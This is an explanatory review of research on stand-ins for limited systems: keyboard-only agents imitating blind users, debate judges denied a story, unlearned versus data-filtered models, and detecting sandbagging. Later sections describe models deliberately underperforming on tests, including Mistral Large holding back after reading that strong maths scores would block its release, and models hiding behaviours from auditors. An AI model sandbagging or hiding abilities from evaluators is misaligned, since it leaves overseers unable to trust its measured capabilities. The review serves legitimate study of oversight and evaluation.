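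The eight blind or low-vision participants controlled the researchers' laptop remotely. They had used screen readers for 14 years on average. They could adjust the laptop's screen reader before starting, but two found that some of their personal shortcuts didn't work on it. The researchers ended any task that ran past about eight minutes.

The Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent did the tasks under three conditions: without restrictions, with only the keyboard, and with a magnified screen. It worked from screenshots, which showed the whole desktop in the first two conditions and only part of it at a time in the third.

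| Who did the tasks | Completed | Average seconds per task | Mouse actions per task | Keyboard actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 99% | 92 | 52 | 21 |
| Blind and low-vision people | 85% | 211 | 0 | 179 |
| Unrestricted agent | 78% | 325 | 38 | 67 |
| Keyboard-only agent | 42% | 651 | 0 | 211 |
| Magnified agent | 28% | 1,072 | 65 | 242 |

The keyboard-only agent has a proxy gap of −43 percentage points as a stand-in for the blind and low-vision group, compared with −7 points for the unrestricted agent. The restriction therefore made the agent a much worse predictor of these people's success. But the unrestricted agent's close match is accidental, because it relied on a mouse and none of the blind and low-vision participants used one.

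Losing the mouse also hurt the agent's performance more than lack of sight seems to hurt experienced people's. The agent's success rate fell by 37 points, while the two human groups differed by 14. The agents apparently tried each task once, which makes the scores 47 and 25 out of 60. A rough 95 percent interval for the drop runs from 20 to 53 points, so the restriction clearly lowered the success rate, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

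The slowdown looks more realistic, but it may come from the step limits. Blind and low-vision people took 2.3 times as long as sighted people, and the keyboard-only agent took twice as long as the unrestricted one. The unrestricted agent could take up to 50 steps, and the restricted agents up to 100. An agent that kept failing until it ran out of steps would take about twice as long because of the higher limit alone.

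The keyboard-only agent did somewhat better at predicting which categories are hard.

| Category | Blind and low-vision people | Keyboard-only agent |
|---|---|---|
| System operations | 94% | 75% |
| Web browsing | 93% | 50% |
| Document editing | 88% | 58% |
| Media | 83% | 8% |
| Workflow | 66% | 17% |

System operations were the easiest category for both the agent and the people in this study, and media and workflow tasks were the two hardest. But the agent completed one of the 12 media tasks, so a company that relied on it would conclude that blind customers can hardly use a media player. The company might then spend its money on the media player, when the people in this study had more trouble moving between programs.

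The magnified agent is hard to evaluate. Its score of 28 percent means it completed 17 tasks, but Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also write that it completed only one browsing task and one workflow task. The study also has no group of magnifier users to compare the agent with. The researchers recruited one person who used both a magnifier and a screen reader but left that person out of their analysis of how blind people work.

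A weaker model, Qwen3-VL-32B, completed 20 percent of the tasks without restrictions and none with either restriction, so its restricted results can't show which tasks are harder than others.

### Checking, repairing and starting again

The blind and low-vision participants worked slowly partly because they checked so much. They waited for the screen reader to finish speaking, and they often repeated an action to confirm that it had worked, much as the blind programmers checked their cursor. They checked which window had the focus and would therefore receive their next keystroke. When something went wrong, they selected the right item or redid the last step, then carried on. They also listened for messages such as "Saved" or "Added to cart" before treating a task as finished.

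The keyboard-only agent rarely made such small repairs. Instead, it often repeated a long series of keystrokes or restarted the task. After a dialog box opened, it often kept sending commands to the wrong program. On many tasks it found the right document and then stopped without doing anything to it.

The agent also used the keyboard differently. Per task, it typed about 126 characters, compared with 36 for the blind and low-vision participants. It pressed the arrow and Tab keys 78 times and used 7 shortcuts, while the participants pressed those keys 130 times and used 14 shortcuts. Much of the agent's typing came from long commands. To compress a folder, for example, it might type an instruction to the operating system, whereas a blind participant would go to the folder and look through the options.

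Some of these differences come from the agents' general habits rather than the missing mouse. All three agents often left out the last step of a task, such as pressing "Save" when exporting a document or "Apply" after changing a setting. The unrestricted agent also typed a lot, entering long web addresses by hand where sighted people usually pasted them. A designer who saw just the keyboard-only agent's recordings could easily mistake these habits for effects of the restriction.

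A single agent also can't represent the variety among blind users. To make the same bar chart in Excel, one participant used 598 actions, 408 of which were steps from one item to the next, while another used 245, including 113 shortcuts. Even experienced users may not know every useful shortcut. When asked to record a chosen part of the screen, all eight sighted participants did it by dragging the mouse, but all eight blind and low-vision participants failed because they didn't know the complex shortcuts it required.

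### A "screen reader" agent that could see

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues call the keyboard-only version a screen-reader agent. The NVDA screen reader was running while the agent worked, but the agent couldn't use NVDA's speech and had no access to the accessibility tree, the list of labelled controls from which a screen reader gets its information. It had a screenshot of the whole desktop instead.

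The agent's situation was nearly the reverse of a blind person's. A blind person who presses Tab and hears "Save, button" knows exactly where the focus is, while the agent had to spot the outline around the button in a picture. It may have lost track of the focus because it lacked this information rather than practice. But it could also see a menu that a blind user would have to find step by step, and its score doesn't show how much this remaining sight helped or how much its lack of adaptation hurt.

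The conditions differed in more than access to the mouse. In the keyboard-only prompt, the researchers told the agent that it was controlling the computer "for a blind user". They also told it to wait briefly after opening parts of the system and to take a screenshot before and after each action. They didn't ask it to pretend to be blind, but the wording could still have changed its behaviour. To measure the effect of the mouse alone, they would need to run both agents with the same general instructions and the same number of steps.

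The limit on steps may matter more for an agent without a mouse. A blind person can press Tab 130 times in a task, but an agent that inspects the screen after every press would run out of steps first. On OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks, the unrestricted model's success rate rises only from 58.1 to 62.9 percent when its limit increases from 50 to 100 steps. Nobody knows whether the keyboard-only agent would gain as little from a higher limit. The agent had one advantage over the people, since its average attempt took almost 11 minutes.

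Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues suggest having future agents repeat the same plan with and without the screen reader's output, which would help separate trouble perceiving the screen from trouble carrying out a plan. They also gave the keyboard-only agent a list of useful shortcuts, but this helped only a little, probably because experienced users have learned much more than which shortcuts exist.

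An agent that really operates a screen reader would be a more convincing stand-in, but it may not be dependable yet. *InterA11y* (2026), a study of agents that look for accessibility errors on websites, describes an earlier system, TaskAudit, that operates screen readers in mobile apps. TaskAudit still reports errors that aren't there and doesn't carry out tasks reliably.

### What newer agents still get wrong

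Nobody appears to have repeated the keyboard-only test with a model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The closest later evidence comes from agents that work for blind people instead of imitating them. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used a GPT-5 agent on their own computers for three weeks and gave it 1,258 commands in 12 Windows programs. The researchers later gave the same commands to four other models.

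GPT-5 fully carried out 52.5 percent of the commands, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a successor to the model in the keyboard-only test, fully carried out 48.5 percent. The other three models fully carried out between 38 and 44 percent. GPT-5 partly completed another 34 percent, finishing about two thirds of the necessary steps on average.

These agents could click, see the screen and read a list of its controls, yet they made some of the same mistakes as the keyboard-only agent. When a participant asked the agent to save a Word file as a PDF, it opened the right menu and selected PDF but never pressed the final "Save" button. When a participant asked it to create a new Excel sheet and then return to the previous one, it couldn't tell which sheet had been open before. Losing track in this way contributed to 61 of GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful attempts.

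Agents with every control available therefore still miss final steps and lose context, so designers shouldn't treat these failures as signs of how blind people work. The study doesn't show whether losing the mouse still causes a 37-point drop, because no agent in it had to work without one.

Its success rates also can't be compared directly with the earlier 78 percent, because participants chose their own commands. Some avoided sensitive tasks such as banking. Some stopped trying certain kinds of task after the agent had failed at similar ones, which probably made the success rate higher than it would have been on everything they wanted to do.

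In another common fault, found in 102 of the 597 unsuccessful attempts, GPT-5 followed a procedure it had learned for one program when the program on screen required a different one. For example, it used steps from Word that didn't work in OneNote. The blindfolded shopper also relied on memory to know where the "pay" button should be, but in GPT-5's case the memory did harm.

### Judges who can't see the story

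Hiding information is also a standard method in research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters can't tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, this training can reward the false one.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method called debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable person or model decides between them. The method depends on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to refute.

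A realistic test of debate as a way to supervise AI would need debaters that are better than people at the task. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) instead gave people different information to create a gap in knowledge. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debating team, read a science-fiction story. The judges saw only a question about the story, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the text. The debaters stood in for future AI systems, and the judges for the people who will supervise them.

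The stories were fictional so that judges couldn't answer from general knowledge. In 91 percent of the debates, the judge began 45 to 55 percent sure of each answer. For comparison, other judges talked to a single adviser, called a consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose correctly in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, there was no difference between the two methods.

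*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters throughout and tested both people and AI models as judges. The debaters, usually GPT-4-Turbo, selected the most persuasive of 16 possible arguments. Debate did help in this version of the experiment.

| Judges | No help | Consultant | Debate | Able to read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
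| People, Michael and colleagues | – | 74% | 84% | – |
| People, Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |
| AI, Khan and colleagues | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

For the AI judges, debate closed about 62 percent of the gap between having no help and having the story. For people, it closed between 70 percent and nearly all of the gap, depending on how well they would have done with the story. The 89 percent figure for people with the story comes from earlier readers who answered harder questions, and Khan and colleagues expect the true figure to be higher.

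The researchers call the judges who couldn't read the story "weaker" but "otherwise as capable" as the debaters. The AI judge was often the same model as the debaters. The researchers also note that future systems may be stronger than their supervisors in ways other than having more information.

### Why a missing text is different from a missing ability

Suppose two debaters disagree about why a captain turned a spaceship back. One says there was a mutiny, and the other quotes a line from the story in which the fuel tank is empty. The quotation gives a judge who hasn't read the story a fact they were missing, and the judge can understand and use it immediately.

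Suppose the debaters disagree about a long mathematical proof that the judge has in full. One says that line 40 is wrong, and the other says it follows from line 12. Quoting either line does little to help a judge who doesn't understand the mathematics. The judge needs an argument simple enough to check, and there may not be one for some proofs.

Michael and colleagues recognised that a long enough debate would close the gap between the debaters and the judge, because the debaters could eventually quote the whole story. To prevent this, they limited quotations in each round to 1.8 percent of an average story and deducted a small number of points from the judge for each extra round. By contrast, more rounds don't reliably help a judge who can't follow the argument.

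A single measure of capability can hide this difference. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines a capability gap with a number κ for each participant and assumes that baseline accuracy depends on it:

accuracy = f(κ)

Here f is an increasing function, so a more capable participant is right more often. The judge's κ must be lower than that of at least one adviser. A clever judge who hasn't seen the story and a poor reader who has seen it but understood nothing would both be right about half the time. Estimating κ from those scores would make the two judges look equally capable, even though a well-chosen quotation would help the clever judge far more.

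Judges' ability affected their accuracy even when none of them had the story. Khan and colleagues had four models judge the same debates, and GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest, was more accurate than the other three on all of them. People also did better than the AI judges with every method. Testing debate with a capable judge who lacks the story is therefore likely to overstate how much debate would help a less capable judge.

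### Weaker judges with full access

Later experiments that let the judge see everything and used a real difference in ability had less encouraging results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the benefit of debate in reading experiments shrinks when the judge can see the passage, so some of that benefit came from finding evidence rather than from better judgment.

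Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weaker AI judges on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks than in the hidden-passage experiments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, add that when nothing was hidden, debate did little better than asking the judge for the answer directly, and could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. However, Khan and colleagues reported large gains with a hidden text when they used roughly the same model as judge and debaters.

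Elasky and colleagues then studied when debate helps a weaker judge. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle. The weaker judge saw the problem and the answer and had to decide whether the answer was correct. In a consultancy, only the model that produced the answer defended it. A debate added a critic, running on the stronger model, that agreed or disagreed with the answer.

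The table shows the five pairs of models. The first two columns of figures give the share of problems each model solved alone. The gain is the difference between debate and consultancy in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct debate verdicts for which it had checked the answer itself.

| Stronger model and judge | Stronger model alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate | Judge checked |
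|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% |

Debate clearly helped three of the judges and made no significant difference to the other two. The size of the ability gap doesn't explain the difference, since the first two pairs had almost the same gap, about 9 points, but only the first judge benefited. With a simpler prompt, that judge's gain fell to 7.3 points, which was still significant.

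In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. If a critic said that a program failed on a particular input, for example, the judge could work through that input. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic said. Adding a critic made the gpt-oss judge check much less than it had in consultancies, where it checked 82 percent of the time.

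Elasky and colleagues can't tell which of these conditions matters more, because they had only five pairs and both conditions were missing in the same two. But the result does show that a hidden-text experiment leaves out the difficulty of checking some arguments. A weaker judge may lack some of the ability needed to check an objection to a program, whereas checking a quotation from a story takes little skill, especially when software has already marked it as genuine.

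When judges already had all the material, debate rounds after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference to the judges' scores, but each new round about a hidden story can reveal more of it. Researchers who used the hidden-story design to decide how long debates should be might therefore choose too many rounds for judges who have all the material.

For a direct comparison, researchers could choose a strong judge without the text and a weak judge with it who are equally accurate before the debate, then show both the same debates. If both improved by the same amount, hiding a text would be a reasonable substitute for lower ability on that kind of question.

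### People and models with mistaken beliefs

Other experiments have tested debate on people who doubt or don't know real facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, and people with mainstream views benefited more.

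Carro and colleagues tested AI judges and 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In each debate, one side defended a true statement and the other a false one. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. The table shows results for single judges who received no instructions about what to believe. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

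| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58%* |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48%* |

The result for people is weaker than it looks. The exact percentages match 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it. A rough 95 percent interval for the final accuracy runs from 47 to 68 percent, so these judges may have done no better than chance after the debate. They also started below 50 percent, so changing their answers at random would have moved their accuracy towards 50. The comparison group, which had a consultant, started at 51 percent and so couldn't improve in this way.

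Most of the AI judges already knew the facts, so they had little to gain from debate. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, is a more informative example of a weak judge. Nobody hid a text from it, and debate lowered its accuracy by 25 points, to about chance. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-story experiment, debate raised the AI judges' accuracy by 28 points. The two studies used different questions and debaters, but a researcher relying on the hidden-story result would not have expected debate to harm a judge.

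Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or false general belief, to imitate people who start out informed or mistaken. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85 percent of the time without such instructions, but 13 percent of the time when told to hold the false belief. After the debate, its accuracy fell further, to 8 percent.

Averaged over true and false beliefs, the instructed Claude judges went from 52 to 51 percent, while people improved by 16 points. A similarly instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 50 to 60 percent, closer to the human result. The researchers warn that these changes may not reflect real persuasion. They had told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the debate contained strong reasons to, so a model's final answer may depend mostly on which instruction it followed.

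## Removing knowledge from a model compared with never teaching it

Hiding a text from a model, or telling it what to believe, does not change its weights. Researchers who want a model that lacks some knowledge can instead train it to withhold the knowledge, train the knowledge out of it, or leave the material out of its training data. All three kinds of model can fail the same test, but what remains in their weights is very different.

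### What each method changes inside the model

A model trained to withhold an ability performs badly under some conditions and normally under others. Researchers often build one with a password, so that it does well only when the prompt contains a certain word or phrase. The password doesn't help with the task, so the good answers must come from ability that is still in the weights.

Unlearning means training a finished model further to remove some of its knowledge, using examples of what it should lose and what it should keep. One method makes the unwanted text less probable. Another trains the model to give every possible next token equal probability when the subject comes up. Others scramble the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. All of these methods change how the model responds to a subject, but much of what it learned may remain.

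Filtering removes documents from the training data, so the weights never adjust to them. This comes closest to a real limit, because the model has nothing to suppress. One example is the 1913 model, whose training data was filtered mainly by date.

### Equal scores before further training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack any knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their test questions cover related but harmless facts. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, and this took out about 8 percent of documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage, a weaker filter used a small language model to put some harmless documents back.

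| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score about 25 percent on either biology test. The filtered models did no better than guessing when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. They did better on multiple choice, perhaps because the options contain clues. In the original set of questions, always picking the longest option scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may remain.

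They also altered the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles activations. The altered model scored slightly lower than the filtered ones on multiple choice and slightly higher when it rated answers separately. On these scores alone, it would look like a good stand-in for a model that had never seen the material.

The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further, on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had tried to keep out. This training ran for 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. They estimate that the filtered models resisted relearning this material more than ten times as well as earlier models altered after training, which typically recover the knowledge within a few hundred steps.

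After further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the test, the circuit-broken model's biology score quickly recovered, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles couldn't have taught the circuit-broken model the answers, so it must have kept the knowledge all along.

The circuit-broken model was also a poor stand-in because it was less able than an ignorant model to use information it was given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it, but circuit breaking made this much harder. Someone who has never learned a fact can still look it up. A company that used the circuit-broken model to predict how an ignorant model would do with a search engine would therefore underestimate the ignorant model.

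Filtering also makes mistakes. In a check on labelled documents, the word list caught 98 percent of the relevant ones, but about half of what it caught was harmless, so a filtered model may also lack some ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

### Identical answers from different weights

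An unlearned model might relearn quickly just because the unlearning was done badly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) tested this by making the unlearning as good as possible, judged by the model's answers.

Researchers trained one model of 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost identical. They did the same with two models of 300 million weights, training one that had learned all four operations of arithmetic to copy one that had learned only addition and subtraction.

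Finally, they gave the models up to 500 steps of training on the missing subject. The models that had once known Korean or multiplication relearned it much faster than the models that had never known it learned it. The copying did not cause this difference, because a new model with random starting weights, trained to copy the same answers, learned the subject about as slowly as the model that had never known it. The copies differed only in their starting weights, so the leftover ability must have been in those weights.

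Ordinary unlearning had the same weakness. With the method that spreads guesses evenly, accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 87 to about 1 percent after at most ten training steps, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88 to about 80 percent. Further training soon restored the model's ability to multiply and divide.

Lee and colleagues found a partial remedy in distillation, or training a new model on another model's outputs. When they distilled an unlearned model into one with random weights, the new model relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a filtered model. Another version needs less computing because it only partly randomises the unlearned model's weights before distillation. At its strongest setting, this version resisted relearning as well as a filtered model while using 60 to 80 percent of the computing needed to train one. With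 Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, it lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by about 5 points, possibly because the researchers could do very little retraining.

### Why the speed of relearning matters

Suppose two models both score zero on multiplication. The first still has the weights for multiplying, but later training blocks its answers. A few examples may be enough to undo the block, and the model can then also solve problems that weren't among them, such as 6 × 9. The second model was never taught multiplication, so it has to learn the whole operation. The amount of retraining each model needs shows how far its weights are from ones that can do the task, which the test scores don't show.

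In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) took models of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia and counted the training steps each needed to predict biology articles as well as a model trained on everything.

| How the model came to lack biology | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
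| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Storing biology separately, then deleting it | 350 | 92 million |

The unlearned model takes 50 steps to recover and the strictly filtered model takes 350, so using the first as a stand-in for the second gives a proxy gap of 50 − 350 = −300 steps.

The last row shows that deleting knowledge can work if developers prepare for it. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of the network for biology, including one of its 32 attention heads (the components that relate words to one another). Articles labelled as biology could change only that part during training, and the researchers set it to zero afterwards. The models were tiny by current standards, and the study measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could answer questions or carry out a task.

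Unequal starting points can't explain all such differences. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares unlearned models that started with nearly the same accuracy on the removed subject but differed in how much they recovered.

How quickly a model relearns removed knowledge depends partly on the training text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on text with a sentence structure similar to the removed material restored more of that material than training on text about the same topic. A fair comparison therefore needs to give the same further training to the model that had the knowledge removed and the model that was never taught it.

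Slow relearning doesn't prove that an unlearned model matches one that was never taught the material. If it relearns more slowly than the never-taught model would learn, it is also a poor guide to how that model would learn. *UNO* (2025) reports on image generators trained to stop producing certain pictures. With handwritten digits, the unlearned models recovered less than a model retrained without those pictures, but with faces they recovered more.

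Researchers can look for leftover knowledge without retraining the model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much information about the removed material remains in the model's activations. The estimate correlated at 0.45 to 0.65 with the success of attempts to recover the material, so it is useful as a warning but can't replace trying to recover the material.

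### Less knowledge than a model that never learned

Unlearning can also lower a fact's probability too much, below what a model that never learned it would give. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares unlearned models with a matching model retrained without the facts in question. Unlearned models passed one common check while giving those facts, on average, only about a seventeenth of the probability that the retrained model gave them. A model that never learned a fact may still rate it as plausible, whereas these models resemble the forecaster who knows the outcome and deliberately avoids predicting it.

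*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) mentions other oddities in such a model, including stock refusals and sudden jumps in how poorly it predicts a text, which can reveal what its developers tried to remove. Unlearning usually counts as successful if the model scores low on the removed subject. That test misses this problem because a score that is too low also passes.

### Training a model down to a weaker model's score

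Sometimes the goal is a model that is less capable in general. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on the answers of a related model with 1.7 billion. By adjusting the strength of this change, they could bring the larger model's score on reasoning questions to within 1.9 points of a chosen level. They couldn't do this with prompts. When they asked Claude Opus 5 for 60 percent of its normal performance, it still got 98 percent right, and when they asked for 40 percent, it got 22 percent right.

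The altered model made different mistakes from the smaller model when their scores were the same. It answered more of the hard questions correctly and more of the easy ones incorrectly. It also chose one answer letter 46 percent of the time, while the smaller model chose its most common letter 27 percent of the time. When the researchers lowered the altered model's score further, up to 97 percent of the new errors were choices of a single letter.

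Much of the lost ability was easy to restore. In one test, Gan and colleagues cancelled the model's preference for that letter, and its accuracy rose from 53 to 73 percent. Yet people who sorted the errors by type, such as faulty calculation or misunderstanding, found the same mixture in both models, so a teacher who read a few of the wrong answers would probably have noticed nothing unusual.

The match was better when the model had to write structured commands for other software, where the altered model's errors closely resembled the smaller model's. A model can easily lose marks on a multiple-choice test by preferring one letter, but there is no similarly easy way to fail at writing a structured command.

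### Adding noise to the weights

Small random changes to a model's weights normally lower its score or leave it about the same. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) suspected that these changes might disrupt whatever makes a model "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, and so raise its score.

They tried about a hundred levels of noise, usually with five sets of random numbers, and calculated an improvement ratio:

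φ = m / b

Here b is the score without noise and m is the best score with it. Since m is the best of many attempts, luck alone can push φ a little above 1. The table gives some of the results. In every row but the last, the underperforming model was prompted to do badly.

| Model and test | φ, normal | φ, underperforming |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
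| Llama-3-8B, school maths | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral Large, school maths | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Mistral Large was asked to do its best on a maths test, but was then shown a note saying that its developers wouldn't release it if it did too well at maths. It solved about 20 of 30 problems. Two versions of the model with added noise solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

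The ratios for multiple-choice tests may overstate how much knowledge the noise recovered. If a model deliberately answers wrongly and scores 5 percent on four-option questions, noise that only made it guess at random would raise its score to 25 percent, a ratio of 5. Guessing can't explain Mistral Large's perfect score, because it had to work out its answers, but 30 problems is a very small sample.

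The method also had weaknesses in the original study. The ratio of 1.18 for Llama-3-8B is close to the 1.14 for the same model on another test when it was performing as well as it could. A simple classifier using only the ratio was 96 percent accurate, but it was less reliable on Phi-3-small. Tice and colleagues had only one case of a model underperforming without being instructed or specially trained to do so, and they warned that noise might damage the abilities needed for harder tasks before it restored them.

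A later test, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable. The researchers added noise to two models trained to withhold ability on certain tests. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models held back and 1.04 where they performed normally. The difference was statistically significant, but it varied so much between tasks that the researchers called the method unreliable. They had seen ratios of around 2 in models prompted to underperform, and Tice and colleagues had found ratios of 3 and 5 in two password-locked models, so the result seems to depend on how developers trained the model to withhold ability.

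Adding noise to a normal model is no better for imitating a weaker one. When Gan and colleagues increased the noise, accuracy changed by less than a point and then suddenly collapsed, and no noise level in between gave a usable stand-in.

### When an altered model is a useful stand-in

An altered model can be a good stand-in if researchers only need to know how the target answers ordinary questions. The bilingual model that copied the English-only one gave almost identical answers, and it became a poor stand-in only after further training. But Lee and colleagues needed the English-only model to make the copy, and researchers who already have the target don't need a stand-in.

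Models that withhold an ability until given a password are more useful for checking evaluators' methods. Researchers can use the password to measure what the model can really do, so they know the right answer before they test a method. If a method for finding hidden ability fails on such a model, the method needs work.

Taylor and colleagues ran a contest with models that withhold ability unless given a password. One team prepared five models, two of which withheld ability, and a second team tried to identify those two without knowing the passwords. Using only prompts, the models' answers and measurements of their activations, the second team classified one of the five correctly. It was suspicious of all three normal models. One of these was a small model that the first team had padded to look bigger, and the second team mistook some of its ordinary failures for signs of withheld ability.

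When the second team was also allowed to train the models, it got two of the five right. Training on a single correct example from a test restored the withheld ability on that test in both models, though the researchers had to confirm this for one of them afterwards because the team ran out of time. The same training raised one normal model's score on a science test by 10 points, so it works well for making sure a model shows what it can do but less well for telling whether the model was holding back.

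Training only part of a model may separate the two cases better. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied hidden behaviours, such as leaving out safety warnings, rather than hidden knowledge. They couldn't distinguish models with such behaviours from models without them using ten kinds of prompt. When they trained only 3 to 25 percent of the adjustable weights, models that already had a behaviour usually learned to show it openly much faster than models without it. When they trained all the weights, the other models caught up. They haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

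Filtered models can provide the opposite check. If a method appears to uncover biology knowledge in a model that never learned it, the method is probably teaching the model or rewarding good guesses. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can run this check without paying to train their own.

Success in recovering hidden abilities from a password-locked model is weaker evidence than failure. Taylor and colleagues warn that these abilities may be easier to recover than those of a model that holds back for reasons of its own, so a method that works on the first may still fail on the second.

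## Whether the findings about people carry over to AI, and how to test a stand-in

The blindfold experiments suggest a warning about AI evaluation. Written out as an argument, it has five steps:

1. A temporarily limited stand-in keeps habits it formed without the limit.
2. The target has adapted to the limit.
3. So the stand-in's results need not match the target's.
4. Restricted and feigning AI models stand in the same relation to models or people that really have the limit.
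5. So these models' results need not match the real ones either.

Others have already made part of this comparison. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recall that researchers used blindfolded sighted people in place of blind people, and they warn against repeating the mistake with language models. *Simulacrum of Stories* (2024), based on interviews with researchers about using a language model as a research participant, likens the practice to disability simulation. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) discusses criticism of AI-generated users alongside criticism of simulated disability.

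All three discuss models that stand in for people. Nobody appears to have applied the argument to a capable model standing in for a weaker one, so step 4 needs its own evidence.

Wang and colleagues also asked four models what it is like to be a person with impaired vision in American society today. They put the same question to people with impaired vision and to outsiders imitating them, then compared the answers using six measures of similarity. In 18 of the 24 combinations of model and measure, the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders'. When asked about immigration, GPT-4 wrote of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

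Wang and colleagues think this happens because online text rarely identifies its author, and because outsiders write many of the passages that name a group. If so, the model has learned how sighted people imagine blindness, which is also what a blindfolded volunteer relies on. However, the 24 comparisons reuse the same answers, and the models date from 2023. The test also concerns what people say about their lives, so it doesn't measure how well a model predicts their performance.

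### A model that loses its pictures

The sighted programmers who tried to memorise lists by ear are an example of step 1. The closest parallel to a blindfold for a machine is in *Do More Modalities Always Help?* by Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026). They trained some models on text and pictures together and others of the same design on text alone. Then they took the pictures away from the first group and tested both groups on text. The tasks included spotting hateful memes and deciding whether a picture supports a sentence.

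In 26 of 27 combinations of design and task, models trained with pictures but tested without them did worse than models trained on text alone. Both had the same information during the test, so the difference must come from training. Removing the pictures lowered F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms, by an average of 4.7 points. The proxy gap, which is the difference between the two kinds of model, was smaller because the text-only models usually scored between the other models' results with and without pictures.

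The loss was larger in designs that mix text and picture information closely, reaching 20.3 points in one case. Sui and colleagues recovered some of it by adjusting one layer of the model to resemble the same layer in the text-only model. This raised the score without pictures from 66.4 to 74.4 on the task of matching pictures and sentences, so part of the loss came from what the model had learned from training with pictures. But the repair requires a text-only model to copy, which is the system the stand-in is meant to represent.

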